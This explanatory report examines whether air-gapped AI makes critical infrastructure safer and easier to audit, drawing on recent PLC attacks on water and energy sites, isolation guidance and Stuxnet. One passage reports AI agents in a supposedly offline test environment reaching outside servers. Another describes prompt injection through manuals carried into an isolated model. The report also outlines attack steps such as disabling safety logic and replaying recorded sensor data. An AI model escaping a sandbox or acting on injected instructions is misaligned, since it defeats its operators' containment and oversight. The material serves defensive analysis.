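# Whether air-gapped AI makes critical infrastructure safer and easier to audit

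## What an air gap is and what operators expect of it

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer system from all outside networks, so that data crosses only when a person carries it, for instance on a USB stick. Armed forces, nuclear plants and other industrial sites have relied on air gaps for decades. Operators of power plants, waterworks and small local grids can now also run AI behind an air gap by using open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameter files and run them without the developer. Operators expect an air-gapped system to be safer because outsiders cannot get at it, and easier to audit because everything it did happened on machines they own.

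*Air-Gapped AI*, a guide by the supplier VIDIZMO, lists the isolated components as the model's parameter files, an inference server (the software that loads the model and answers requests to it), a searchable index of documents, an application and its database. The index is used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from passages fetched from a document store. According to VIDIZMO, most functions still work after disconnection, a smaller group works only with a manual procedure, and some stop working.

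In *Air-Gapped Security in a Connected World*, a webcast for the security training company SANS, Nguyen (2026) calls the air gap one of the "most trusted, and most misunderstood" security controls. It is misunderstood partly because people also use the term for systems that still have a wired connection to the outside.

### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical equipment such as a turbine or a water pump. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue model, which arranges a company's equipment in levels, from machinery at the bottom to business offices at the top. The examples below follow CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies.

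| Level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Sensor readings become training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment according to a fixed program | A small pre-trained model on the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
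| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, which store past readings | A model predicts when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | A language model or AI agent helps to plan work between engineering and business staff |

CISA and its partners find predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This division is already becoming less clear. Dale Peterson (2026), who runs the S4 conference on industrial security, described a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude answered one simple prompt by pulling the schedule from a factory's production management system, comparing it with actual output in the plant software, and then searching other systems for the main causes of the shortfalls. The project took less than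 a week, while such work used to take months. Peterson calls himself slightly more than a novice in AI, and a demonstration doesn't show how a system performs in daily operation. But he plausibly concludes that projects once too expensive to approve will now go ahead, and that they depend on connecting systems that used to be separate. Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameter files, so an ordinary plant that wanted this particular set-up would need a connection to the outside.

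### Five degrees of isolation

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, October 2026) divides the range between a cloud service and a sealed room into five stages, numbered C0 to C4. The paper presents this scale as a proposal, not an established standard, and no regulator uses it. The scale is useful here because it links each degree of connection to how updates arrive and which risks matter most.

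| Regime | Connection | How updates arrive | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0: cloud-connected | Permanent broadband; the model runs wholly or partly in the cloud | Continuously, under the provider's control | Trust in the provider, privacy of data in transit |
| C1: edge-assisted | The model runs locally, with the cloud as a fallback | Frequent synchronisation | Leaks over the fallback path |
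| C2: offline-capable | The system works offline and connects from time to time | Scheduled windows | Tampered updates, stale information |
| C3: disconnected, controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | Signed files over controlled channels, including one-way links | Origin of the files, the supply chain |
| C4: air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | By hand, with verification before use | Insiders, covert channels, auditability |

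A signed file carries a cryptographic signature that shows who approved it and that it hasn't changed since. A covert channel is a hidden way to get data out of a machine that has no ordinary connection.

C0 and C1 can have the same internet connection and differ only in where the model runs, so running a model on the operator's own server does not by itself isolate it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis argue that the main danger at C0 and C1 is data leaving over the network, while at C3 and C4 it is the update supply chain, removable media and the people on site. They base this on reasoning rather than incident counts, but it follows fairly directly from what remains once the network is removed.

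Sales material tends to blur these distinctions. Iternal's *Air-Gapped AI for Energy, Utilities & Mining* advertises one product, AirgapAI, for fully air-gapped OT networks, field laptops and substations with intermittent connectivity. A substation that connects intermittently belongs at C2, regardless of what its software is called.

### Why a diode, a firewall and "internet off" are not air gaps

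A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in one direction only, typically with a light transmitter at one end of a fibre and a receiver at the other. It gives strong protection because no command can travel back. Software executive Eric Vaughan said in an October 2026 keynote that the US nuclear regulator accepts either a diode or an air gap for separating reactor safety systems from outside communication, as Dolejš reported in *Firma řízená agenty* for the Czech magazine Computertrends. But data can cross a diode continuously without anyone carrying it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis reserve "air-gapped" for an interface with no physical connection, where every transfer is manual and under human control, so they put permanently installed diodes at C3.

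The diode's direction also matters. Kris Voorspoels of the diode supplier OPSWAT, writing in Intelligent CISO, recommends one that lets information into an AI environment, while Vaughan wants one that lets information out of the control network. The inward diode keeps data from leaking out of the AI environment, but it can still pass a doctored manual to the model. The outward diode prevents anyone from sending commands into the plant, but by design it lets plant data leave the site's control network.

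A firewall leaves the network connection in place and filters traffic according to rules. An administrator can change those rules, and so can an intruder with a stolen administrator password. Agilicus' *2026 Pwned by Progress* describes a slower failure, in which staff keep adding exceptions to get devices working until the firewall is still on but no longer provides real protection. Vallas, of the hardware-isolation company Goldilock Secure, says that in the NotPetya and SolarWinds attacks, intruders with valid credentials rewrote or disabled the access controls meant to stop them. Both companies sell alternatives to firewalls, but their point holds regardless of their products, because any barrier that depends on settings can be removed by changing them.

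The same reasoning settles whether a network can be air-gapped while sharing equipment with others, which practitioners still dispute. On the Tech Field Day Podcast's *Virtual Networks are Air Gapped*, one speaker held that a storage network is air-gapped if no route leads to it, even when it shares equipment with everything else; another thought the term implied physical isolation. The second speaker is right, because shared equipment is a physical connection and a configuration change would restore the route.

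In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access reached outside systems, including servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dolejš reports Vaughan's comment that no one had unplugged a cable and that the isolation was only an "internet off" setting on a shared cloud computer. The incident is evidence against software barriers, but it does not show how a real air gap would have performed. According to a CISA report on election systems that Vaughan also cites, the "air gap" was often only an assumption, and assessors took full control of the network within hours or days.

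Isolation can also be temporary. Nozomi Networks' *CI Fortify* summarises joint guidance from the Five Eyes governments on disconnecting vital OT during an attack, which implies that these systems are normally connected.

### Safety, security and auditability

In a plant, "safer" covers both functional safety and security. Functional safety is the protection of people and equipment from physical harm. Security is the protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. Because the two differ, CISA and its partners keep the terms strictly separate. Auditability is a third property, the ability of someone other than the operator to establish what a system did, with which model and data, and why.

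The separation matters because a system can fail without an attacker. In Computertrends' *Chybující AI?*, the Gartner analyst Wam Voster predicts that by 2028 a misconfigured AI system will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. His example is a forecasting model on a power grid that mistakes rising demand for instability and disconnects whole regions. Voster offers no case in which this has happened, but such a failure needs no network connection, so an air gap would not prevent it. His remedy is a functional safety measure, an override that authorised operators can reach in time.

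Removing the connection can improve security while making a system less safe and harder to audit. It keeps out intruders, but it also keeps out the supplier's engineer, who might have noticed a fault remotely, and deprives an outside examiner of a second copy of the records.

### The four claims

Suppliers and advocates of isolated AI claim that fewer attackers can reach the system, data stays on site, the model's behaviour does not change without notice, and the logs are complete and stored locally.

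Silode's *Air-Gapped AI* gives the shortest version of the first expectation, that "An adversary who can't reach a system can't disable it." This is a supplier's slogan, but researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have argued along similar lines for more than a decade that critical functions' exposure to digital networks should be deliberately limited. Their argument is stronger for sites that cannot patch their systems, because those sites have good reason to isolate them. *The 2026 Aspen Cyber Summit at Plaintext Speed* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that speakers at a November 2026 security conference said OT patch rates are as low as 10 to 20 percent at some sites, and that some devices are still connected directly to the internet.

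Blocking an attacker's access to the server protects against less than it seems to, however. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI partly because cloud models are open to prompt injection, in which text that the model processes contains instructions to it. A model on an isolated server also processes text, so an attacker can inject instructions without reaching the server if they are in a manual that a technician carries in.

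Suppliers' most confident claim is that data stays on site. Iternal states that OT data "never leaves" the OT network. InfraShield (2026), announcing a rack-mounted AI computer for nuclear operators, promises that prompts, documents and operational context remain inside the organisation's own environment. Neither promise amounts to an air gap. InfraShield describes equipment that sends no sensitive data to public cloud services, and a machine at C1, C2 or C3 could fit that description if configured properly. Only C4 relies on the absence of a wire, rather than on configuration, to keep data in, and even there people can carry data out.

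The third claim depends on who controls updates. At C0 the provider changes the model continuously, and a customer may learn of a change from the answers. At C4 each new model file is brought in by hand and staff verify it before use, so the old file stays until someone replaces it. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. New documents in the index also change the answers. The plant may also change while the model stays the same, which makes the model less accurate. Engineers call this drift.

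Iternal's comparison table describes its own audit trail as "Local, complete" and that of cloud services as "Vendor-controlled". Isolation keeps a log local but does not make it complete. Galpin-Swan (2026), in *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models*, points out that an organisation hosting a model locally still has to build monitoring, reporting and audit inside the boundary. His employer, DXC Technology, sells that kind of engineering, but his observation counts against the simpler sales pitch that isolation alone provides a complete audit trail. Auditability as defined above also needs someone other than the operator, and nobody else can vouch for a log that only the operator holds.

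### The case for keeping AI out altogether

Vaughan supports air gaps but opposes putting AI inside them. He heads GFI Software, IgniteTech and Khoros. At a conference held by GFI's exclusive Czech distributor, he expanded on his essay "AI Can't Kill Us If It Can't Reach Us". As Dolejš reports it, Vaughan argues that making models trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline, while limiting what they can reach is an engineering problem with a known solution. He adds that conventional defences relied on expert time being scarce, because finding the one badly configured machine took an expert weeks, and that AI has removed this scarcity.

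He derives two rules from this for a short list of systems whose capture could endanger lives on a large scale: power grid control, water and wastewater, national payment settlement, air traffic control, emergency dispatch, and the command of weapons. The first is that nothing may enter them from outside. They should run on separate networks over dedicated lines, with a diode wherever data has to leave. The second is that operators should install no AI inside them, because an air gap protects against AI from outside but not against AI the operator has installed. He names agent platforms sold for "fully disconnected" operation in critical infrastructure as an example of what to refuse. He would let a model read plant data that has passed through a one-way link into a separate system, but not write to the controls.

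Vaughan answers the objection that isolation is inconvenient by citing the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, where deliveries stopped because of an attack on the billing system, not the pipeline controls. He concludes that operators should isolate systems where physical harm is possible and leave the rest connected. The example fits his argument poorly, because a perfectly isolated control network would have left the billing system exposed and the fuel might have stopped anyway. He concedes that air gaps can fail, as Stuxnet showed, and makes the more modest claim that, with isolation, an attack that software could otherwise cause by accident again requires a person, a plan and physical presence. He adds that critical systems are no place for innovation, and thinks the objection that they are already isolated is only partly true.

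The second rule is harder to apply. CISA and its partners list small predictive models that already run on some PLCs, and Vaughan, as reported, did not settle in his talk whether his ban would cover an anomaly detector of that kind. His objection is clearest for an agent with access to valves and weaker for an assistant that only searches manuals, though a technician who follows a wrong answer can still turn the wrong valve.

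Vaughan's design also conflicts with the suppliers' second claim. Iternal promises that data never leaves the OT network, but this design requires data to flow out, in one direction, to a model located elsewhere. An operator who wants both the separation and the confidentiality would have to isolate the receiving system too, and would then have a second disconnected site to update, monitor and audit.

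## Attacks on internet-connected water and solar controllers, 2025–2026

Good evidence supports Vaughan's rule that nothing from outside may enter a critical control system. Between December 2025 and July 2026, attackers disabled or altered controllers at American water utilities and at Polish wind and solar farms. In every case where investigators have explained how the attackers reached the controllers, they used an internet connection. The attacks did not depend on AI at the victims' sites, so they are evidence about the risk of connecting controllers and are relevant to AI only to the extent that an AI tool adds a connection.

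### The US warning of 7 April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the FBI, CISA and partner agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were breaking into programmable logic controllers (PLCs) exposed to the internet (*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, updated 22 July 2026). Since at least March, the group had disrupted PLCs at local government bodies, water utilities and energy companies, and some victims lost money or had to interrupt operations.

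The attackers ran the PLC manufacturers' programming software on rented servers and connected to the controllers much as a maintenance engineer would. They copied the project file, which holds a controller's program and settings, and changed or deleted parts of it. They also manipulated the data on operators' screens and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone in the control room knowing. At one site they overrode only the instructions that kept the process within safe limits and left the rest of the program working, so the safety function failed even though the equipment had no fault.

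The controllers were badly configured and exposed to the internet, and the agencies said they were not reporting a new flaw in the products. Physically disconnecting the controllers would have stopped the attack at its first step, the connection from the rented server. A gateway that admits only known users would have stopped it there too, and a gateway can require a second proof of identity even when the controller behind it cannot.

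Some controllers have an even cheaper protection, a physical switch on the front. When the switch is set to "run", nobody can change the program remotely, so staff have to go to the cabinet for every legitimate update. The agencies also advise staff to check the program before setting the switch to "run", because doing so locks in whatever is on the controller, including any changes an attacker has made.

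### Minnesota, 26–27 July 2026

Four days after the agencies updated their warning, attackers hit the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026) reported the state's confirmation on 28 July. The state's IT agency gave the same number to The Hacker News for *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026).

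Braham had the clearest interruption. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, public works staff there noticed a well malfunctioning. They isolated the affected equipment, loaded a backup and had the plant running again after an hour and a half. Nobody lost water, because the water tower that the well fills usually holds two days' supply. Staff in Plymouth found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. They took the controllers off the cellular network and ran the sites by hand.

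How the attackers got in is less certain than many accounts suggest. State officials told The Hacker News that the intrusions had similar methods of access, but would not describe those methods. Plymouth's response shows that its controllers used cellular links. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) quotes CISA as saying that attackers targeted more than 100 exposed water systems nationwide in July, commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* adds that such controllers often had default or weak passwords, and Akoto's *Iranian hackers and America’s Achilles heel on water* (2026) also names default passwords as the weakness. Neither the state nor CISA has confirmed this for the Minnesota systems.

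The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued on 30 July, covers incidents in at least seven states. Attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and were "turning on and setting passwords", which locked out their operators. Some controllers may have had no password before the attacks. Utilities reported flooding and loss of water pressure, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Also on 30 July, CISA (2026) linked the campaign to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

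CISA's alert also warns operators who believe their equipment is isolated that suppliers and contractors sometimes install undocumented cellular modems that routine scans miss. A network diagram that shows an air gap is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked the cabinets for modems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that many small and medium-sized utilities leave security settings to contractors, who use default credentials and weak passwords. The FBI and EPA noticed similar third-party set-ups at several victims, which lets an attacker reuse one successful method.

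No government has officially attributed the Minnesota attack. The security firm Tenable suspects CyberAv3ngers, a group with links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) notes that CyberAv3ngers and another group, APT IRAN, later claimed responsibility. These claims are weak evidence because attackers benefit from exaggerating what they did.

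### Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company in Poland. CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report* on the attacks in January 2026. The attackers targeted the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Each affected site had a device in its substation that served as both a firewall and a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel for remote users. Users could log in to it from the internet without a second proof of identity. CERT Polska also found that operators in the sector often use the same accounts and passwords at many sites.

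Once inside, the attackers used default credentials on several kinds of equipment. They loaded corrupted firmware onto controllers, deleted system files and wiped operator computers. The farms lost contact with the grid company but kept generating electricity.

The US agencies tell utilities to put a VPN or a gateway in front of each controller. The Polish farms already had one, but it failed because of how the operators had set it up.

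### Disconnection compared with cheaper measures

| Attack | Step that a physical disconnection would have blocked | Cheaper measure |
|---|---|---|
| US controllers, from March 2026 | The connection from a rented server to the PLC | A gateway with a second login check; the switch in "run" position, against program changes only |
| Minnesota, July 2026 (route not officially confirmed) | The connection through a cellular modem | A private mobile network; probably also a strong password on the PLC |
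| Polish farms, December 2025 | The login to the internet-facing firewall | A second login check and different passwords at each site; new passwords on the controllers to limit the damage |

The FBI and EPA's recommendations include private mobile networks, on which the phone company keeps a utility's modems separate from the public internet so that strangers scanning for controllers don't find them. This suits water utilities well, because their pumps and towers are spread over a wide area and must be monitored remotely. If Plymouth had permanently disconnected its 16 affected sites, it would have needed its own cables or a crew to drive around and read the gauges.

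Cheaper measures would probably have been enough in all three cases, so none of them proves that a controller needs an air gap. But someone has to set those measures up correctly and maintain them. Tenable, quoted in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), observes that small utilities typically have no dedicated OT security staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that about 420 of roughly 151,000 US water plants participate in WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing security information. Only about a third of those plants serve residential communities all year, but 420 is still a small fraction of that third. For a utility with no one to maintain a gateway, disconnecting a controller that doesn't need remote access from the internet is the more dependable choice.

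In SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said five federal agencies had warned that attackers were using AI to write working attack scripts for Siemens controllers. If such attacks now take less skill, more people can attempt them, and exposed controllers are a greater risk. This strengthens the case for taking controllers off the internet, but it does little to support air-gapped AI, since even a perfectly isolated AI server in Braham's control room would have left the city's controllers just as exposed.

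### CI Fortify

Governments were working on a broader response before the Minnesota attack. CI Fortify (CI stands for critical infrastructure) began in Australia in October 2025, when the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, set operators two goals. The first was to be able to disconnect vital OT and its supporting systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping critical services running. The second was to be able to rebuild those systems completely, in case an intruder got in before they were disconnected or left behind something that activates afterwards.

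CISA launched an American version in May 2026. TechInformed reports that CISA wants operators to prepare for weeks to months of isolation. It wants them to assume that telecommunications, internet access and suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to the OT network. Operators start planning by deciding how much water or power their most important customers need, then identify the equipment that can deliver it.

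On 28 July 2026 CISA (2026) announced more detailed joint advice with Australia and other partners. *Advice for isolating vital systems* distinguishes physical separation from isolation. A physically separate network shares no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers, with any other. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the network and keep operating. Separation must come first, because a plant cannot safely unplug a switch that its pumps and accounts department both use. The agencies accept separation by software settings only as a stopgap.

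An isolation point is a place in the network where staff can make the cut. In the agencies' example, a fictitious electricity company cuts in stages:

1. It ends remote workers' access to OT.
2. It ends remote access from its own premises.
3. It severs all links between OT and other networks.
4. It drops its less important links to other companies' OT.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

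The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. The agencies advise operators to keep the plan on paper. They also advise testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one system alone may miss something it needs from another.

These hidden dependencies are the hardest part of the exercise. Plant computers may take the time from an internet source, or rely on an office server to translate machine names into network addresses. Logins, security certificates, shared storage and backups may also be handled outside the plant. The joint advice is for operators to replace such dependencies with local ones. It does not list software licences, but when CISA launched its programme, it asked suppliers to identify licence terms and contracts tied to server connections that could stop a customer from isolating or even rehearsing isolation.

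### An AI tool that depends on a licence or a supplier

An AI tool can have all of these dependencies even when its model runs on site. Suppose a waterworks keeps a maintenance assistant on its own server, with the model file and manuals stored locally, but the software must contact the supplier's licence server every 30 days. The assistant would work during an afternoon's test with the network cable unplugged. But if the plant were isolated for three months, the licence would lapse within the first month, while staff were doing by hand many of the jobs that software usually does.

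Other parts may fail sooner. If staff log in through the company directory on the office network, nobody can open the assistant after the third stage of the plan above. If the server sets its clock from the internet, the clock drifts once that connection is cut, and the timestamps in its log gradually stop matching those of the control system. The assistant still answers, but it becomes harder to work out later what a technician read before turning a valve.

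Remote support from a supplier is harder to replace than a licence check. If only the supplier's engineers know how to restart the server or reload the model, a small fault can disable the tool until the connection returns. An engineer may not be available to visit either, since operators will compete for the same suppliers in a crisis, according to the joint advice.

Operators can deal with most of this through the contract and the server setup. They need a licence that works offline for longer than the planned isolation, local logins, a local clock, and tested copies of the software and model on site. They also need a staff member who has restored the system from those copies at least once. A useful test must run longer than the licence interval, or at least simulate its expiry by moving a test machine's clock forward.

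Before paying for all that, an operator should ask whether the assistant is a vital system. If the pumps run and staff can find the paper manuals without it, the operator can plan to let it stop, as long as no vital process relies on its output. A model that helps control a microgrid is harder to do without.

### Crisis isolation and permanent isolation

Under CI Fortify, operators should be able to disconnect, but they can stay connected the rest of the time. A plant with a good isolation plan can still install patches, give suppliers access and send them telemetry (usage and performance data that helps them spot faults), except while it is isolated. The joint advice lists the risks of isolation: software falls behind on patches, outsiders see less of what is happening, and staff depend on removable media that may be infected. The machines that check those media may also miss new malicious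 code because they no longer receive updates. A permanently air-gapped plant has to manage these risks every day, especially the delay in patching.

Crisis isolation can come too late. The July attackers needed only to change an address and a password to lock operators out, and Braham's staff noticed the trouble when a well malfunctioned. Isolating the system then helped them recover, but the attackers had already got in. A utility that disconnected its controllers after reading the 22 July update would have avoided a break-in over the internet, though few small utilities could switch to manual operation at every warning. Disconnecting also does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so both the Australian and American plans include rebuilding.

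The better policy for water and solar controllers is to take them off the public internet permanently and keep the ability to cut any remaining private links. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) describes complete physical isolation at every site as unfeasible for many utilities. The joint advice allows for this by recommending that, where a network has to cross a phone company's lines, operators treat those lines as hostile and encrypt the traffic with dedicated equipment rather than rely on the controllers' built-in encryption.

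## Stuxnet and the routes into isolated plants

Physically disconnecting the American and Polish controllers would have stopped their attackers at the first step, but disconnection did not protect Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Malicious code called Stuxnet reached the industrial controllers there without an internet connection, very probably because people carried it in on laptops and USB sticks. Public knowledge of the attack comes mainly from two analyses of the code, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) by the security firm Symantec and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by the control-system specialist Ralph Langner. Langner worked out what the attackers intended the code to do to the plant.

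### What happened at Natanz

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that broke often, so the plant had a protection system. When a centrifuge started to vibrate, valves closed it off and staff replaced it while the others kept running. If the gas pressure then rose in the remaining machines, another set of valves let the excess out.

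The oldest known version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that it was in circulation by November 2007. The code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. The plant's own program kept running, but it received only the recorded readings and its commands had no effect. Operators' screens and automatic alarms received the same recording. The Langner Group (2011) noted that Symantec had confirmed its finding about the fake readings, so this claim doesn't depend on one analyst.

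Langner infers from the code that the attackers avoided destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once, because Iranian engineers would quickly have found the cause. The attackers seem to have wanted the rotors to wear out early, so that the sabotage would look like poor reliability.

In 2009 the attackers changed to a simpler method. The new version ran the centrifuges about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill, then brought them back up to speed. It suspended the plant's own program, which normally updated the stored speed values, so any screen that displayed those values would have shown the last normal ones. Langner shows that many accounts are wrong to claim that this version also replayed recorded readings.

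It is still unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had other causes. He estimates that the attack set Iran's programme back two years.

### Contractors and carried media

The early version spread only inside project files for the software that engineers use to program Siemens controllers, so someone had to bring an infected file to the right computer and open it. The later version could also copy itself across a local network and onto USB sticks. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of them, somebody had plugged the same infected stick into three computers.

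Langner states as fact that the attackers got in by infecting contractors, who were allowed into the plant and had weaker security than it did. Symantec suggests that a contractor or an insider may have brought Stuxnet in, but labels this speculation. The code is good evidence that Stuxnet was carried in on removable media, because its developers designed it to spread that way. The contractors' role is a plausible inference, and neither analysis identifies the person who brought Stuxnet in.

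Symantec found that the attackers had put everything needed for the sabotage into the code, because the target computers probably had no internet access. When Iran blocked the attackers' servers in August 2010, the attackers could no longer monitor or change the campaign, but the code already on the controllers could carry on alone. Cutting the connection during an attack, as CI Fortify recommends, would not have stopped the sabotage.

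Every authorised transfer into an air-gapped system is therefore a possible way in. A contractor who plugs a laptop into a control cabinet bypasses any firewall or data diode. An air-gapped AI server adds more of these transfers, because someone has to bring in its model files, manuals and software updates. A poisoned model file can do harm even on a computer with no other malicious code.

The air gap makes transfers rarer than a permanent connection would, so staff can check each one, but they can only catch what their tools recognise. Someone submitted the first version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus products, in 2007. According to Langner, the industry took six years to identify it as malware, and managed it only by using what analysts had learned from later versions.

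Staff also break inconvenient rules. Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* reproduces the recollections of a man named Henkel, who says that American pilots used the same USB sticks on classified and unclassified systems. He says personnel in Afghanistan bought the sticks at local markets, which America's enemies began supplying with infected ones. This is one man's account, but in 2008 an infected stick in a military laptop did bring a worm called Agent.BTZ into the US Department of Defense.

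### Records written by a compromised system

Any archive of past readings at Natanz would have stored the 21-second loop as genuine data. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed the loop, because such a log reveals only changes made after the readings are stored, and these readings were already false. Symantec found that Stuxnet also hid its changes to the controller's program, so an engineer who opened the program on an infected computer would not have seen them. The US agencies' advice to check a controller's program before locking the controller with its front switch therefore works only if the check is done from a clean computer.

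An AI monitor that looks for abnormal readings would have had the same difficulty, because it would have received the same recording. It might have detected that the same 21 seconds kept repeating, since real sensor noise doesn't repeat exactly, but only if its designers had thought to check for repetition.

Evidence from outside the controllers could have exposed the attack. Langner thinks staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. His laboratory found that an infected monitoring computer sent unusual messages to the controllers every five seconds, which a specialist recording the network traffic could not have missed. An isolated plant could get similar evidence from a pressure gauge or vibration sensor that has its own recorder and is not on a shared network. Without one, an auditor can establish only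 what the controller reported.

Operators have a reason not to check one air-gapped computer against another on the same isolated network. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage code from 2005 that slightly altered the results of high-precision engineering and physics software. Repeating a calculation on a separate system would have revealed the error, but the code copied itself to other computers on the same network, so a second machine in the same building could have produced the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS has not identified all the programs the code targeted and names no victim, so fast16 is evidence of what attackers built but doesn't show that they caused harm.

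### USB drives in documented attacks

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) then known to target air-gapped networks. Attackers had developed them over 15 years. All 17 used USB drives to move data across the gap, and all served espionage, though at least one could also carry out sabotage. ESET knew three of them only from leaked documents.

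Most of the frameworks first infected a computer with an internet connection. When someone plugged a USB stick into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the stick so that the user would carry it to the isolated network. In a few cases there was no connected computer, and an accomplice on site apparently did the work by hand. About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attackers could not send new commands to the infected machine.

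Researchers still demonstrate exotic covert channels, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*. But ESET found no confirmed attack that used one, while it found 17 frameworks that relied on USB drives.

The 17 frameworks are only the ones that somebody found. ESET discovers new malware largely through telemetry from its customers' computers, and air-gapped computers send none. Several frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them. ESET also counted only malware with a hidden way of passing data between the isolated system and the attacker, which leaves out malware that only destroys files and intruders who come in over a forgotten cable. The finding about USB drives is therefore strong evidence about espionage malware but weaker evidence about other ways into an isolated plant.

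Later attacks on air-gapped systems also used USB drives. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports ESET's finding that a group called GoldenJackal stole data from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times. In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a group linked to North Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that the group's malware used the same USB stick to carry commands in and hidden copies of stolen data out. Five of the campaign's six tools were new to researchers, so attackers were still developing tools for this route.

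### Sites that are isolated in name only

An attacker doesn't need a USB stick to reach a supposedly air-gapped system if it is actually connected to an outside network. CISA's report on election systems and its warning about undocumented modems both describe this problem.

A case made public in June 2026 shows how long such a mistake can last. The security firm Sygnia reported that a group it calls Velvet Ant, which it links to China, had broken into a network with no direct internet access. The earliest traces went back to 2016, according to The Hacker News (2026). *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the victim as an unnamed provider of critical national infrastructure and calls its network air-gapped. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it more accurately as a segment without direct internet connectivity. The attackers took over a public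 web server and moved through internal servers connected to the segment, a path that would not have existed with a real air gap.

Once inside, the intruders replaced the programs that check usernames and passwords on Linux computers. ESET had found only Windows malware in its 17 frameworks, but given this attack, an operator should not assume that a Linux-based AI server is safe. The intruders also falsified file dates, which made it harder to reconstruct what they had done.

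The lack of an internet connection then made repairs harder. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* explains that replacing a login program incorrectly could have locked out the legitimate administrators, who couldn't simply download clean copies. Investigators had to build a replica of the systems in a laboratory and test each step there first. Centrum.cz compares the intruders' stay of about ten years with the median of 122 days that the security firm Mandiant gives for espionage cases in its *M-Trends 2026*. This compares one extreme case with a median, and the intruders' skill at hiding may explain more of the difference than the isolation does.

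Neither the warnings nor this one break-in can tell us what share of supposedly air-gapped sites have a hidden connection.

### How many attackers an air gap excludes

Defenders of isolation reply that Stuxnet was exceptional. Symantec estimated that the worm may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers, and that they needed a copy of the plant's control equipment for their tests. Langner believes the test site must have had working centrifuges containing real uranium gas. ESET attributes all 17 frameworks to the kind of organised, persistent group that often works for a state.

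Attackers ran most of the frameworks in ESET's review entirely from outside, and the person who carried the USB stick could be an ordinary employee who didn't know what was on it. The head of the Indian Air Force therefore goes too far when he says, in Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, that people cannot mount a cyber attack on his air-gapped networks and so the remaining threat is from insiders.

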